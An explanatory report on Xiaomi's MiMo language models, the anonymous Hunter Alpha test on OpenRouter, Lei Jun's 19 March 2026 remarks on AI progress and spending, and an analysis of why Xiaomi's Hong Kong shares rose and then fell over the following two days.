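# Lei Jun's March 2026 remarks on Xiaomi's AI progress and spending, and the share price reaction

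## Xiaomi, its AI models and its shares before 19 March 2026

Xiaomi is a Chinese company that makes smartphones, household devices and electric cars. Lei Jun founded it in 2010 and is still its chairman and chief executive, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 2018. On 19 March 2026 the company disclosed that it had built an AI model that had circulated anonymously for a week as Hunter Alpha. Lei wrote that Xiaomi's progress in AI might be much faster than people could see, and that the company would put more than 16 billion yuan into AI that year. The shares rose as much as 5.8% that day, Reuters reported in *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* (2026). They fell 8.6% the next day.

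Xiaomi earns its money from hardware. Its 2025 revenue was 457.3 billion yuan, a quarter more than the year before, according to Caixin's *Smartphone Sales Pressure, EV Uncertainty Cloud Xiaomi's Record Earnings* (2026). Home devices and other connected products brought in 123.2 billion yuan of that. Cars brought in 106.1 billion, more than three times the 2024 figure, on deliveries of 411,100 vehicles. Phones made up most of the rest. Xiaomi already had many devices that might run an AI system. In December 2025 it counted 742 million monthly users and more than a billion connected devices.

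### Language models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, short pieces of text that are often only part of a word. The program calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers measure and pay for their use of a model in tokens, which is why usage figures run to billions and trillions.

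The calculation depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. In the simplest design, the model uses every parameter to produce every token. Many large models instead use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer holds many separate blocks of parameters and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. In Xiaomi's model of December 2025, nearly every layer has 256 such blocks and uses eight at a time, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model needs, while the number of active parameters, those used for any one token, roughly determines how much computation each token requires.

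A third measure is the context window, the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. A long window is most useful for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human prompting. An agent that repairs a program may have to read dozens of files, run tests, read the error messages and try again, and all of that has to fit in the window. Early in 2026 many people in China started using OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, and developers there wanted models that worked well with it.

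Companies mainly offer AI models either by publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model, known as an open-weight model, or by keeping the parameters private and selling access over the internet. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface and publishes rankings of how much each model is used.

### MiMo-7B and MiMo-V2-Flash

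MiMo is the name of both Xiaomi's family of AI models and the team that builds them. The encyclopedia article *Xiaomi MiMo* dates the first release, MiMo-7B, to 30 April 2025. With seven billion parameters, the model was small enough to run on a single high-end graphics card.

Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2025) reports in *MiMo* that it first trained MiMo-7B to predict text from about 25 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, raising the share of mathematics and code to around 70% partway through. The team then trained the model on worked examples. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, giving the model problems from a collection of 130,000 in mathematics and programming, all with answers that a program could check, and rewarding correct attempts. The finished model scored 55.4 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, up from 24.3 before the worked examples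 and reinforcement learning. Its final score was 4.7 points above that of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

In the spring of 2025 Xiaomi showed that it could train a small model to reason well about mathematics and code, but it did not yet have a general rival to the leading Chinese models. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions across many subjects, the model scored 68.7 before its later training, against 81.8 for a model of similar size from Alibaba.

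Xiaomi presented MiMo-V2-Flash at a partner conference in Beijing on 17 December 2025, according to Wallstreetcn (2025), and published its weights. The model has 309 billion total parameters, about 44 times as many as MiMo-7B. Only 15 billion are active for each token, so it uses only about twice as much computation per token as MiMo-7B.

Much of the engineering went into reducing the memory and computation needed for long texts. A model of this kind relates each new token to the earlier ones, a step called attention, which takes steeply more computation as the text grows. MiMo-V2-Flash limits attention to the most recent 128 tokens in five of every six layers, and only the sixth covers the whole text. For long texts, this cuts the memory and computation that attention needs to nearly a sixth. To check whether this reduced quality, the team first tested the design on a smaller model of 32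 billion parameters. The version with the short window averaged 46.3 on three sets of hard reasoning problems, against 42.4 for a version with full attention. Surprisingly, a 512-token window did worse than the 128-token one on tests of long texts. The team hypothesises that a very short window makes the two kinds of layer specialise more clearly.

In the later stages of training, the team built specialist models for separate fields, then trained a single model to match each specialist, token by token, in that specialist's field. The main result was a score of 73.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and the fixes are checked by running tests. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* ranked the model first among open-weight models for software engineering. On most reasoning tests it was roughly level with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, two leading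 Chinese open-weight models, though it has about half as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2 and a third as many as Kimi K2.

Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, presented MiMo-V2-Flash in Beijing in her first public appearance for Xiaomi. She studied at Peking University's school of electronics and computer science, according to the university's *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch as she Soars* (2026). She then worked at Alibaba's research academy, where she led work on a multilingual model, and later at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose inexpensive models unsettled American technology shares in 2025. At DeepSeek she was a core contributor to DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model, according to zhangxinyue's *Xiaomi Unveils Fast, Low-Cost AI Model* (2025) on the news site TMTPost. The article also mentions press reports from late 2024 that Lei had recruited her with a package worth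 tens of millions of yuan a year.

Luo's start date is less clear. Caixin's *Xiaomi Unveils Trio of Large AI Models in $8.7 Billion Bet* (2026) dates her arrival to November 2025, about a year after those reports and about a month before the launch of MiMo-V2-Flash. A model of that size takes longer than a month to train, so either Luo was working with the team before November or she took over a project that was already well advanced. It would therefore be a mistake to credit her with everything Xiaomi achieved in AI during 2025.

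### The Hunter Alpha test

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026 and was free to use. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026), the model's profile page, advertised one trillion parameters and a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. That is four times the context window of MiMo-V2-Flash and enough for about 750,000 English words. The page described a model for agents and mentioned OpenClaw. According to the page, the provider logged every prompt and reply and might use them to improve the model.

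Such anonymous tests were already common. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had run on OpenRouter as Polaris Alpha. In February 2026 a model named Pony Alpha appeared there, and five days later the Chinese company Zhipu confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system. Users get a strong model for free, and the developer gets many real tasks and feedback that isn't influenced by its brand.

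Many people decided that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's, and the brand influenced how they judged it. DeepSeek had not yet released V4, its next large model, which Chinese media expected as early as April. NDTV's *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing*, a Reuters story from shortly before the disclosure, gave reasons for the suspicion. Hunter Alpha's trillion parameters and million-token context window matched what the media had predicted for V4. In Reuters' tests, the chatbot's replies described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. When asked who had made it, the chatbot gave only its name, parameter scale and context window length. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the best clue was the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a reasoning style is hard to disguise and reflects how a model was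 trained.

None of this was strong evidence that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's V4. Several companies could have been building a model of that size, and a shared cutoff date proves little. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, found that Hunter Alpha's handling of tokens and signs of its internal design differed from DeepSeek's existing systems, and correctly concluded that it was probably not V4. Xiaomi's team had learned from DeepSeek's published work, which may explain the resemblance that Dewhurst noticed. Xiaomi's report on MiMo-7B credits DeepSeek-V3 as the inspiration for one of its training techniques, in which the model learns to predict several tokens ahead. Nobody has established whether that kind of borrowing would show in a model's reasoning style.

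The rumour probably helped the test, because developers might have been less interested in a phone maker's model than in one that might be the next DeepSeek. Hunter Alpha had processed more than 160 billion tokens by Sunday 15 March, and more than one trillion by the time Xiaomi announced that it was an early internal test build of its new flagship model, MiMo-V2-Pro.

Accounts of the disclosure differ by a day, most likely because of time zones. Reuters put it on Wednesday 18 March, and OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* (2026), the service's page for the finished model, gives the same release date. Chinese reports put it in the early hours of Thursday 19 March, Beijing time, and Caixin also dates the launch to Thursday. When it is before 8 a.m. in Beijing, it is still the previous day in Greenwich, and in March the same is true of New York until noon Beijing time. One published copy of the Reuters story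 is dated 18 March but reports Thursday's trading in Hong Kong, so its date must come from a time zone well behind Beijing's. Hong Kong's public broadcaster had the story on its site by 12:45 p.m. local time on Thursday, under the headline *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026).

The Hong Kong exchange closes at 4 p.m. and reopens at 9:30 a.m. If Xiaomi made its announcement in the early hours of Thursday, that day's session was the first in which the news could affect the share price.

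MiMo-V2-Pro has more than one trillion total parameters, of which 42 billion are active, making it roughly three times the size of MiMo-V2-Flash by either measure. It kept the mix of short-attention and full-attention layers, with seven short-attention layers for each full-attention layer. Xiaomi said another week of work after the Hunter Alpha build had made the model better with long texts and steadier in agent tasks. Unlike MiMo-7B and MiMo-V2-Flash, it was not open-weight at launch. Developers had to use Xiaomi's paid service, although VentureBeat reported that Luo had promised to publish a version once the models were stable enough.

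### The fall in the shares

Xiaomi's shares had fallen 45% as rising memory chip prices threatened the profit on its phones. They traded at HK$61.45 in June 2025 and at HK$33 on 27 March 2026, a week after the events described here. Xiaomi bought back its own shares more than 30 times, spending 4.8 billion yuan, but the decline continued.

Makers of cheap phones have little margin to absorb a rise in the price of memory chips. Contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, were more than 75% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited by Caixin. Memory's share of the cost of a phone's components had risen from 10–15% to 30–40%, and could reach half. The bank Jefferies estimated that phones under 1,100 yuan (about $150) accounted for nearly 60% of Xiaomi's sales. Buyers of such phones notice even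 small price increases. Rival makers began raising some prices by 200 to 500 yuan in March. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said that increases were inevitable but that the company would delay them for as long as it could, giving priority to market share.

That choice protects sales at the expense of profit, and profit was already shrinking. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue from phones and connected devices fell 13.7% from a year earlier, to 79.7 billion yuan, and net profit fell 23.7%. Revenue from home devices fell 20.4% after the Chinese government cut subsidies for buyers. The car business was growing fast and had begun to make money, but its operating profit for 2025 was only 900 million yuan, against an adjusted net profit of 39.2 billion for the company, so it could not make up for a bad year in phones. It also faced a new 5% purchase tax on electric cars in 2026 and less generous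 trade-in subsidies, just as Xiaomi was preparing to launch a new version of its SU7 sedan.

Some investors also bet that the shares would fall. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price and keep the difference. Short interest in Xiaomi, the portion of its freely traded shares that short sellers had borrowed and sold, had grown from about 2% to 7.3%, a large bet against a company of this size. These short sellers would eventually have to buy Xiaomi shares to return what they had borrowed, and if the price went up, they would lose more the longer they waited.

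Xiaomi's shares began to rebound before the disclosure, early in the week of 16 March, rising 5.6% on that Monday alone. Hunter Alpha was still anonymous then, and public guesses about its developer centred on DeepSeek, so Xiaomi's announcement cannot explain the start of the recovery.

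## What Lei Jun said on 19 March and the evidence he gave

Lei discussed Xiaomi's AI work twice on Thursday 19 March. During the day he posted on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, and in the evening he presented the new SU7 in Beijing. The post contained the rankings, the remark about fast progress and the figure of 16 billion yuan. At the evening event he made a larger pledge of at least 60 billion yuan over three years. Some news reports don't separate the two, but investors in Hong Kong could trade on the post that afternoon, while the event began three hours after the market closed.

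### The Weibo post

The fullest English version of the post is in 真灼财经's *Xiaomi (01810.HK) will hold a launch event for the new generation SU7* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial outlet. Its timestamp is 04:08, most likely GMT, which would be 12:08 p.m. in Beijing.

Lei first announced that Xiaomi was releasing MiMo-V2-Pro, a trillion-parameter model, that day. He wrote that it ranked eighth in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, and fifth if one counted brands instead of models. He also pointed out that fifth place put Xiaomi ahead of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to 中国宁波网's *每小时成本超3万美元！沉寂半年后小米罗福莉直播大模型训练过程* (2026), a Ningbo news site's reprint of an article from The Paper. He added that the model was only just finished and that Xiaomi would improve it quickly.

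Lei then wrote that Xiaomi had kept a fairly low profile in AI and that its actual progress "may be much faster than what people see". This hedged claim compares Xiaomi's actual progress with what outsiders knew of it, not with the progress of other companies, so it could be true even if Xiaomi was behind its rivals.

RTHK's *Xiaomi to take 60b yuan plunge into 'new-era' AI* (2026), an AFP story, keeps Lei's hedge, translating the sentence with both "perhaps" and "may be". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the sentence as a forecast that Xiaomi's progress "could accelerate faster than anticipated", but Lei was describing work Xiaomi had already done. He made his forecast separately, when he promised rapid upgrades.

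It is debatable how low Xiaomi's profile had been. *Xiaomi joins global AI agent race with lower-priced models*, an article by Peng on the news site Jiemian, reports that the company's president, Lu Weibing, said progress in large models had "far exceeded expectations" when Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December. The company had been making the claim for three months, though few people outside China seem to have noticed.

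*“AI才女”罗福莉直播展示“钞能力”*, an article in China's *National Business Daily* (每日经济新闻), gives the spending claim in the original Chinese. In close translation, Lei wrote that Xiaomi's research and development and capital investment in AI would exceed 16 billion yuan this year alone. "Alone" translates *jiù*, which here suggests that the sum is already large and that more will follow. Lei did not split the sum between research and development and capital investment, which here means spending on long-lived assets such as servers.

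Lei ended by writing that if Xiaomi kept investing, it would certainly earn an impressive report card in the AI era. He gave no date or measure of success.

### The launch event that evening

The event began at 7 p.m. and was mainly about cars, though it also featured a laptop and a watch. Lei again discussed MiMo-V2-Pro. According to Park and Baptista of Reuters, he said developers around the world had found that the model had a high IQ and a high EQ and carried out tasks quickly and accurately. He also praised the team, whose average age was 25. More than half of its members held doctorates or had come from Peking University or Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities.

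Lei then pledged to invest at least 60 billion yuan, about $8.7 billion, in AI over the next three years. RTHK reported that he did not specify what the money would go to. Dolphin Research's *Xiaomi (Spring Launch)* (2026), an investment research firm's summary of the event, listed three areas for the investment, which were large models, AI applications and "embodied intelligence" (AI that controls robots and other machines). Lu Weibing gave the same list five days later, so Xiaomi had at least broad areas in mind, though it had not given a public budget for any of them.

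The 60 billion is also easy to confuse with Xiaomi's older, larger plan to spend 200 billion yuan over five years on research and development in core technologies, including chips, operating systems and AI. Zhang (2026) reported that plan for the business news service Yicai in *Xiaomi to Invest Over USD8.7 Billion in AI During Next Three Years*.

Xiaomi released three models that day. The flagship, MiMo-V2-Pro, handled only text. MiMo-V2-Omni also took in images and sound, and MiMo-V2-TTS turned text into speech. Lei's claims about rankings concerned only MiMo-V2-Pro. Xiaomi had trained it in many agent frameworks, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, so that it would learn to call tools and finish long tasks in each.

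### Conflicting reports of the 16 billion yuan

The Standard mistakenly gave the sum as HK$16 billion. The Chinese text gives it in yuan, the currency of Xiaomi's accounts. At that week's exchange rates, HK$16 billion was worth about 14.1 billion yuan, roughly an eighth less than Lei's figure.

The Reuters account differs in two ways. Park and Baptista wrote that Lei had revealed that Xiaomi's budget for AI *research* this year had exceeded the 16 billion yuan announced earlier, which leaves out capital spending and implies that Xiaomi had raised its budget within hours. A reader relying on this version would expect servers and data centres to come on top of the 16 billion, although Lei's post had included them in that figure.

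Lu Weibing's remarks on the 24 March earnings call are a good check on Lei's post, because executives tend to choose their words carefully when they speak to investors and analysts. Lu said Xiaomi expected its combined research and capital investment in AI to exceed 16 billion in 2026 and to reach 60 billion over the next three years, according to Zhitong's *Lu Weibing* (2026). The 16 billion threshold is the same as in Lei's post. If the budget had grown on the evening of 19 March, Lu would have had good reason to give the new figure. Because he was describing expected spending for 2026, the 16 billion cannot be money that Xiaomi had already spent in 2025.

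Lei used the figure again on Monday 30 March, when he announced a hiring programme for AI specialists. TechNode's *Xiaomi CEO Lei Jun announces launch of AI talent recruitment programme* (2026) reports it as 16 billion yuan for AI research and development and capital spending this year, omitting "more than". The figure is therefore best read as more than 16 billion yuan for research and capital spending combined in 2026.

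### From eighth in the world to fifth by brand

Lei's evidence for Xiaomi's progress in the post was MiMo-V2-Pro's ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on several tests into one score. The model scored 49, and Xiaomi's pages ranked it eighth worldwide and second among Chinese models. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), published a day after Lei's post, ranked it tenth. VentureBeat reported both positions in the same article.

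Neither company's announcement explains the difference in rank. The companies may have counted closely related models and tied scores differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, for example, had the same rounded score of 49 and ranked one place higher. New entries can also lower a model's rank overnight. The difference is small, but the firm that runs the index, which never used the number eight, is the better authority on its own ranking.

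The rank by brand comes from keeping only each developer's best model. OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than one model above Xiaomi's, and these shrink to one entry per company. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis and, for the three American leaders, from a republished summary of the index by AI Info Trend, in *Which Large Language Model Leads in Intelligence, Speed, and Cost?*

| Developer | Best model | Index score |
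|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 57 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | 50 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Pro | 49 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 Beta | 48 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 47 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 397B | 45 |

Xiaomi's fifth place by brand is correct on these numbers, whether its model ranked eighth or tenth. Counting by brand is a fair way to measure how many companies had built a better model. It is less useful to a developer, who can choose any of the seven or nine models ranked above Xiaomi's. Xiaomi led xAI by one point, and xAI's model was still in beta.

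Xiaomi held fifth place for less than a week. The Chinese company MiniMax had released its M2.7 model on 18 March, the day before Lei's post, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M2.7*. The model scored 50 in Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), published on 25 March, which moved Xiaomi to sixth by brand and third in China. Artificial Analysis had not mentioned M2.7 on 20 March when it compared MiMo-V2-Pro with its Chinese rivals, so M2.7 was probably not yet in the ranking when Lei wrote. His claim looks accurate for the day he made it, but any such position was temporary because four Chinese companies were within three points of one another.

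### What the index measured

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax* lists nine tests for version 4.1, which followed the version in use in March. They include expert-level science questions, research problems in physics, scientific programming, work at a computer's command line, customer service for a bank and reasoning over long documents. A high score therefore requires broad ability, but it is little guide to how pleasant a model is to use or how well it writes Chinese.

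Two of the component tests are more informative about MiMo-V2-Pro than the overall score. One, GDPval-AA, gives models the kind of tasks that office workers do and rates the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, a model rated *D* points below another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of their comparisons.

MiMo-V2-Pro had a rating of 1426, the highest of any Chinese model, just ahead of GLM-5 on 1406. Under the rating formula, that 20-point lead means MiMo-V2-Pro should win only about 53% of comparisons with GLM-5. It should win about 20% against GPT-5.4, which had 1667, and 23% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had 1633. On agent work, which Xiaomi built the model to do, it was level with the best Chinese models and well behind the leading American ones.

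The other test, AA-Omniscience, measures factual knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. MiMo-V2-Pro scored +5, ahead of GLM-5 on +2 and Kimi K2.5 on −8. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored +33. Xiaomi's gain came mostly from its model declining more often when it did not know an answer. MiMo-V2-Flash gave a wrong answer in 48% of those cases, and MiMo-V2-Pro did so in 30%. This is a practical improvement for agents, because an invented fact early in a long task can spoil every later step.

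Xiaomi's own comparisons were more flattering, though inconsistent. On its product page, Xiaomi claimed that the model surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.6 at coding and approached Claude Opus 4.6 in general agent performance. The page also gives results from two tests built around OpenClaw. MiMo-V2-Pro scored 81.0 on PinchBench, above Sonnet's 79.2, but 61.5 on ClawEval, where both Claude models scored 66.3. In part of its release note, Xiaomi made a more modest claim, placing the model in the same tier as the American companies' previous models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on coding, agent and tool-use benchmarks. The modest claim fits the outside evidence better, since Sonnet 4.6 led MiMo-V2-Pro by 52 to 49 on the independent index.

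### The price of using the model

Artificial Analysis also records the cost of running the whole index on each model, which is a better guide than a price list because some models use far more tokens than others to reach the same answer. MiMo-V2-Pro cost $348. GLM-5, which scored one point higher, cost about $547 at the median price of the companies that host it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.2 cost $2,304 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2,486, around seven times as much as Xiaomi's model.

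MiMo-V2-Pro cost less to test than GLM-5 mainly because it produced fewer output tokens, 77 million compared with 109 million. The two models had nearly the same list prices. At $3 per million tokens, MiMo-V2-Pro's output accounts for about $231 of the $348.

The available comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is of list prices. Xiaomi charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for inputs under 256,000 tokens, and double that for longer ones. Sonnet cost $3 and $15, and Opus $5 and $25. An agent job that reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 10,000 would therefore cost about $0.23 with MiMo-V2-Pro, $0.75 with Sonnet and $1.25 with Opus. Xiaomi advertised its price as one-fifth that of either Claude model. For this job, that is about right for Opus, but Xiaomi's price is closer to a third of Sonnet's.

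At least one Chinese rival was cheaper than Xiaomi, an objection Dolphin Research raised the morning after the event. It put MiniMax's output price at $1.20 to $2.40 per million tokens, against Xiaomi's $3 to $6, and expected MiMo-V2-Pro to look like weaker value once users had to pay. Its note misstates the model's active parameters as 4.2 billion instead of 42 billion and wrongly calls it multimodal, but the price comparison is sound. At the prices VentureBeat lists for MiniMax M2.7, $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, the job described above would cost about seven cents, less than a third of Xiaomi's price.

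Later test results strengthened the objection. Artificial Analysis found that M2.7 matched GLM-5's score at less than a third of its running cost, or under about $182. M2.7 also scored one point higher than MiMo-V2-Pro at roughly half the cost, though Xiaomi could still offer its million-token context window.

### Usage on OpenRouter

At the evening event, Lei turned from test scores to popularity, saying that Hunter Alpha had topped OpenRouter's daily chart on several days. Park and Baptista put the model's total usage at more than 1.5 trillion tokens on 19 March, up from one trillion at the disclosure, and took this as a sign that developers liked the model. Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, reported for Yicai on 23 March that MiMo-V2-Pro ranked first among all models on OpenRouter for the week as a whole.

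But Hunter Alpha was free, and Xiaomi followed it with a week of free access through five agent frameworks, including OpenClaw and Cline. Dolphin Research attributed the ranking partly to the giveaway, which it described as a warm-up for the launch. Even at Xiaomi's lowest full price for input, 1.5 trillion tokens would have cost developers about $1.5 million. If they had been paying, many would surely have used less or chosen something cheaper.

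Token counts also overstate how many people use a model. A person chatting with a model may use a few thousand tokens, while an agent fixing a program can use hundreds of thousands on one task, many of them from rereading the same files at each step. A fairly small group of programmers using agents for free can put a model at the top of such a chart.

The applications that sent Hunter Alpha the most traffic were all coding tools, and Xiaomi took this as confirmation that the model was useful and reliable in real development work. The traffic is some evidence for that, because programmers can run the code and quickly find out when a model is poor, and even a free model wastes their time if it breaks their software. They also chose it without knowing that Xiaomi had made it, though the DeepSeek rumour probably attracted some of them.

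The usage Lei cited shows that developers were willing to try the model on serious work. The Artificial Analysis scores he cited are better evidence that the model was good, because they do not depend on who pays.

### Whether progress had been faster than people saw

Outsiders had underestimated Xiaomi. For a week engineers used its model and guessed that it came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's current model, V3.2, scored 42 on the index, seven points below MiMo-V2-Pro. Xiaomi had also done part of the work out of public view. VentureBeat reported that Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, said the main decisions about the model's structure dated from months earlier, before the sudden demand for agents. Both facts support Lei's remark as he worded it, because he was writing about what people could see.

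The evidence on speed is less striking. Xiaomi went from 41 points with MiMo-V2-Flash to 49 with MiMo-V2-Pro in three months, partly by building a model three times as large. MiniMax also gained eight points in one month, between M2.5 and M2.7.

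## Why the shares rose on 19 March and fell on 20 March

Xiaomi's shares rose 3.4% on Thursday 19 March and fell 8.6% on Friday 20 March, which left them 5.5% lower than on Wednesday. The Hong Kong market fell on both days, so Thursday's rise went against the market and part of Friday's fall was due to the wider decline.

### Prices on the two days

| Time | Price (HK$) | Change from previous close |
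|---|---|---|
| Wednesday close | 35.14 | |
| Thursday open | 36.06 | +2.6% |
| Thursday, 10:32 a.m. | 36.96 | +5.2% |
| Thursday high | 37.18 | +5.8% |
| Thursday, 3:41 p.m. | 36.30 | +3.3% |
| Thursday close | 36.32 | +3.4% |
| Friday close | 33.20 | −8.6% |

Xiaomi's shares rose 3.36% on Thursday, from HK$35.14 to HK$36.32, then fell 8.59% on Friday to HK$33.20, for a two-day loss of 5.52%. The prices from Wednesday's close to Thursday afternoon come from a quote page by the Hong Kong data service etnet (2026). AASTOCKS's *HSI Closes Down 223 Pts as BABA/ XIAOMI Subtract* gives Friday's close and a fall of HK$3.12, which add up to Thursday's close. The financial news service Finet also published the 3.36% figure for Thursday's gain.

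A quote of HK$36.36, up 3.53%, that circulated on Thursday morning implies a Wednesday close of HK$35.12. The two-cent difference probably arose because the price and the percentage came from slightly different times.

By 3:41 p.m. on Thursday, investors had traded 318 million Xiaomi shares for HK$11.6 billion, an average of about HK$36.50 each. The shares closed on Friday 9% below that average.

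### Abnormal returns

An abnormal return is a share's movement minus the movement one would expect from the market that day. In its usual form,

abnormal return = *R* − *βM*

where *R* is the share's return, *M* is the return of a market index and *β* (beta) is how strongly the share tends to follow the index. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically falls 1.5% when the index falls 1%. The full version also subtracts the share's average daily drift, which is too small to matter over two days.

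The Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, is the natural index to compare with Xiaomi's shares. It fell 112 points, or 2.19%, to 4,996 on Thursday 19 March, according to RTHK's *HK stocks joins regional retreat at Israel escalation* (2026). Iran had fired missiles at oil and gas sites around the Gulf after Israel attacked an Iranian gas field, and Tencent, one of the largest Chinese internet companies, fell nearly 7% after reporting its results. On Friday 20 March the index fell another 2.48% to close at 4,872, according to RTHK's *HK down as week ends badly for mainland markets* (2026).

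If Xiaomi follows the index one for one (a beta of 1), its abnormal return was 3.36 − (−2.19) = +5.55 percentage points on Thursday and −8.59 − (−2.48) = −6.11 points on Friday. Both figures depend on the assumed beta.

| Index and assumed beta | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng Tech, beta 0.5 | +4.5 points | −7.4 points |
| Hang Seng Tech, beta 1 | +5.6 points | −6.1 points |
| Hang Seng Tech, beta 1.5 | +6.6 points | −4.9 points |
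| Hang Seng Index, beta 1 | +5.4 points | −7.7 points |

The signs stay the same, although the sizes vary. The tech index could account for all of Friday's fall only if Xiaomi had a beta of about 3.5, which is implausible for a company of its size.

Xiaomi is also part of the tech index, so its own share price affects the benchmark. If Xiaomi made up 8% of the index, the other members fell about 2.7% on Thursday and 1.9% on Friday, and Xiaomi's abnormal returns against them were about +6.0 and −6.6 percentage points.

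Over the two days, the tech index fell 4.6% and Xiaomi's shares fell 5.5%. Most of Xiaomi's loss therefore matches the general fall in technology shares, and its two large abnormal returns nearly cancel out.

Xiaomi's shares often move a lot in a day. Hang Seng Bank's *小米周四發佈新一代SU7 留意購25886、沽23266* (2026) lists a warrant, a traded right to buy Xiaomi shares at a fixed price. The warrant's price implied a standard deviation of about 52% a year in the shares' returns, or about 3.3% a day after dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. By that measure, Thursday's closing gain was ordinary, though the market was unusually bad that day, while Friday's fall was more than two and a half standard deviations. Headlines on etnet's page also show the shares up about 5% during the day on 11 February, 6 March and 16 March, when Xiaomi made no such AI announcement.

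An abnormal return excludes the effect of the market, but it can't separate the effects of several pieces of news about the same company. Researchers usually average over many companies that made similar announcements, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. That isn't possible with one company and two days, so the explanation has to rely on the order of events and on how comparable shares moved.

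### Why the shares rose on Thursday

The timing supports the view that the shares rose because of the disclosure that Hunter Alpha was Xiaomi's. The disclosure came in the early hours of Thursday, and the shares opened 2.6% higher that morning. HSBC's *滙豐輪證早報* (2026), a newsletter for warrant traders, gives the Hang Seng Index's high for the day as 25,738, which was 1.1% below Wednesday's close. Xiaomi was therefore at least 3.7 percentage points ahead of the index at the first trade, about two-thirds of its lead at the close. This means that something between Wednesday afternoon and Thursday morning caused most of the rise.

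By midday Xiaomi was up 4.3% and the tech index was down 1.6%, according to AASTOCKS's *HSI Dives 432 Pts at Midday as TENCENT Slides*, which mentioned the new model alongside the rise. Xiaomi's lead over the index narrowed from 5.9 percentage points at midday to 5.6 at the close.

The timing makes it harder to credit Lei's Weibo post with much of the rise. The shares were already up 5.2% at 10:32, and the earliest English report of the post probably appeared just after the morning session ended. Lei may have posted early enough to affect the morning's trading, but the shares didn't outperform the market after the post had spread. His remark about fast progress and the 16 billion yuan figure may have helped the shares keep their gain.

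A model release could raise a hardware company's value, but hardly through developers' fees. Even Hunter Alpha's heavy traffic would have earned only about $1.5 million. Investors who bought because of the model must have been betting on its use in phones, cars and home devices, or on the team's competence.

General enthusiasm for AI shares cannot explain Xiaomi's rise on 19 March, because MiniMax fell 13.9% and Zhipu 11.3% that day, Finet reported. These two companies had the models closest to MiMo-V2-Pro in the rankings, and some investors may have sold their shares because they now had a stronger competitor. Other explanations for the falls are at least as likely, since Tencent had just announced much higher spending on its own AI products.

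The SU7 launch is the main rival explanation. Lei had said he would launch the car on Thursday evening, and Hang Seng Bank reported that announcement together with Monday's 5.6% rise. AllMind's *Xiaomi shares jump 5% ahead of updated SU7 EV launch*, a summary of an Investing.com story, made the same connection. Some traders buy before a launch hoping it will attract attention, and more may have bought on the day itself.

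The car makers Chery and Geely also rose on Thursday, by 3.9% and 1.1%, while the wider market fell, and Finet grouped Xiaomi with them. Higher oil prices may have made electric cars look more attractive to investors. Xiaomi's rise was not unusual compared with Chery's alone. The car makers' gains are the best evidence that the AI news only partly explains Xiaomi's rise, though two companies are a small sample and neither had a launch that evening.

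The launch date was public by Monday, however, so if anticipation of the launch had raised the price, some of the rise would probably have come before Thursday. The quotes on etnet's page imply that the shares closed at about HK$35.20 on Monday. They closed at HK$35.14 on Wednesday, almost unchanged, while the Hang Seng Index rose 0.7% over the same two days. These figures also count against the idea that Thursday's rise merely continued the rebound from earlier in the week, because that rebound had stalled.

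Short sellers may have made the rise larger, since a higher opening price would have pushed some of them to buy shares back. Such buying is usually a response to a rise, so it would not explain why the shares opened higher. Ordinary trading figures do not show it either, because they do not separate short sellers' purchases from others.

The disclosure best explains the timing. The SU7 and demand for car makers' shares probably contributed too, but nobody can tell from the prices how much each did.

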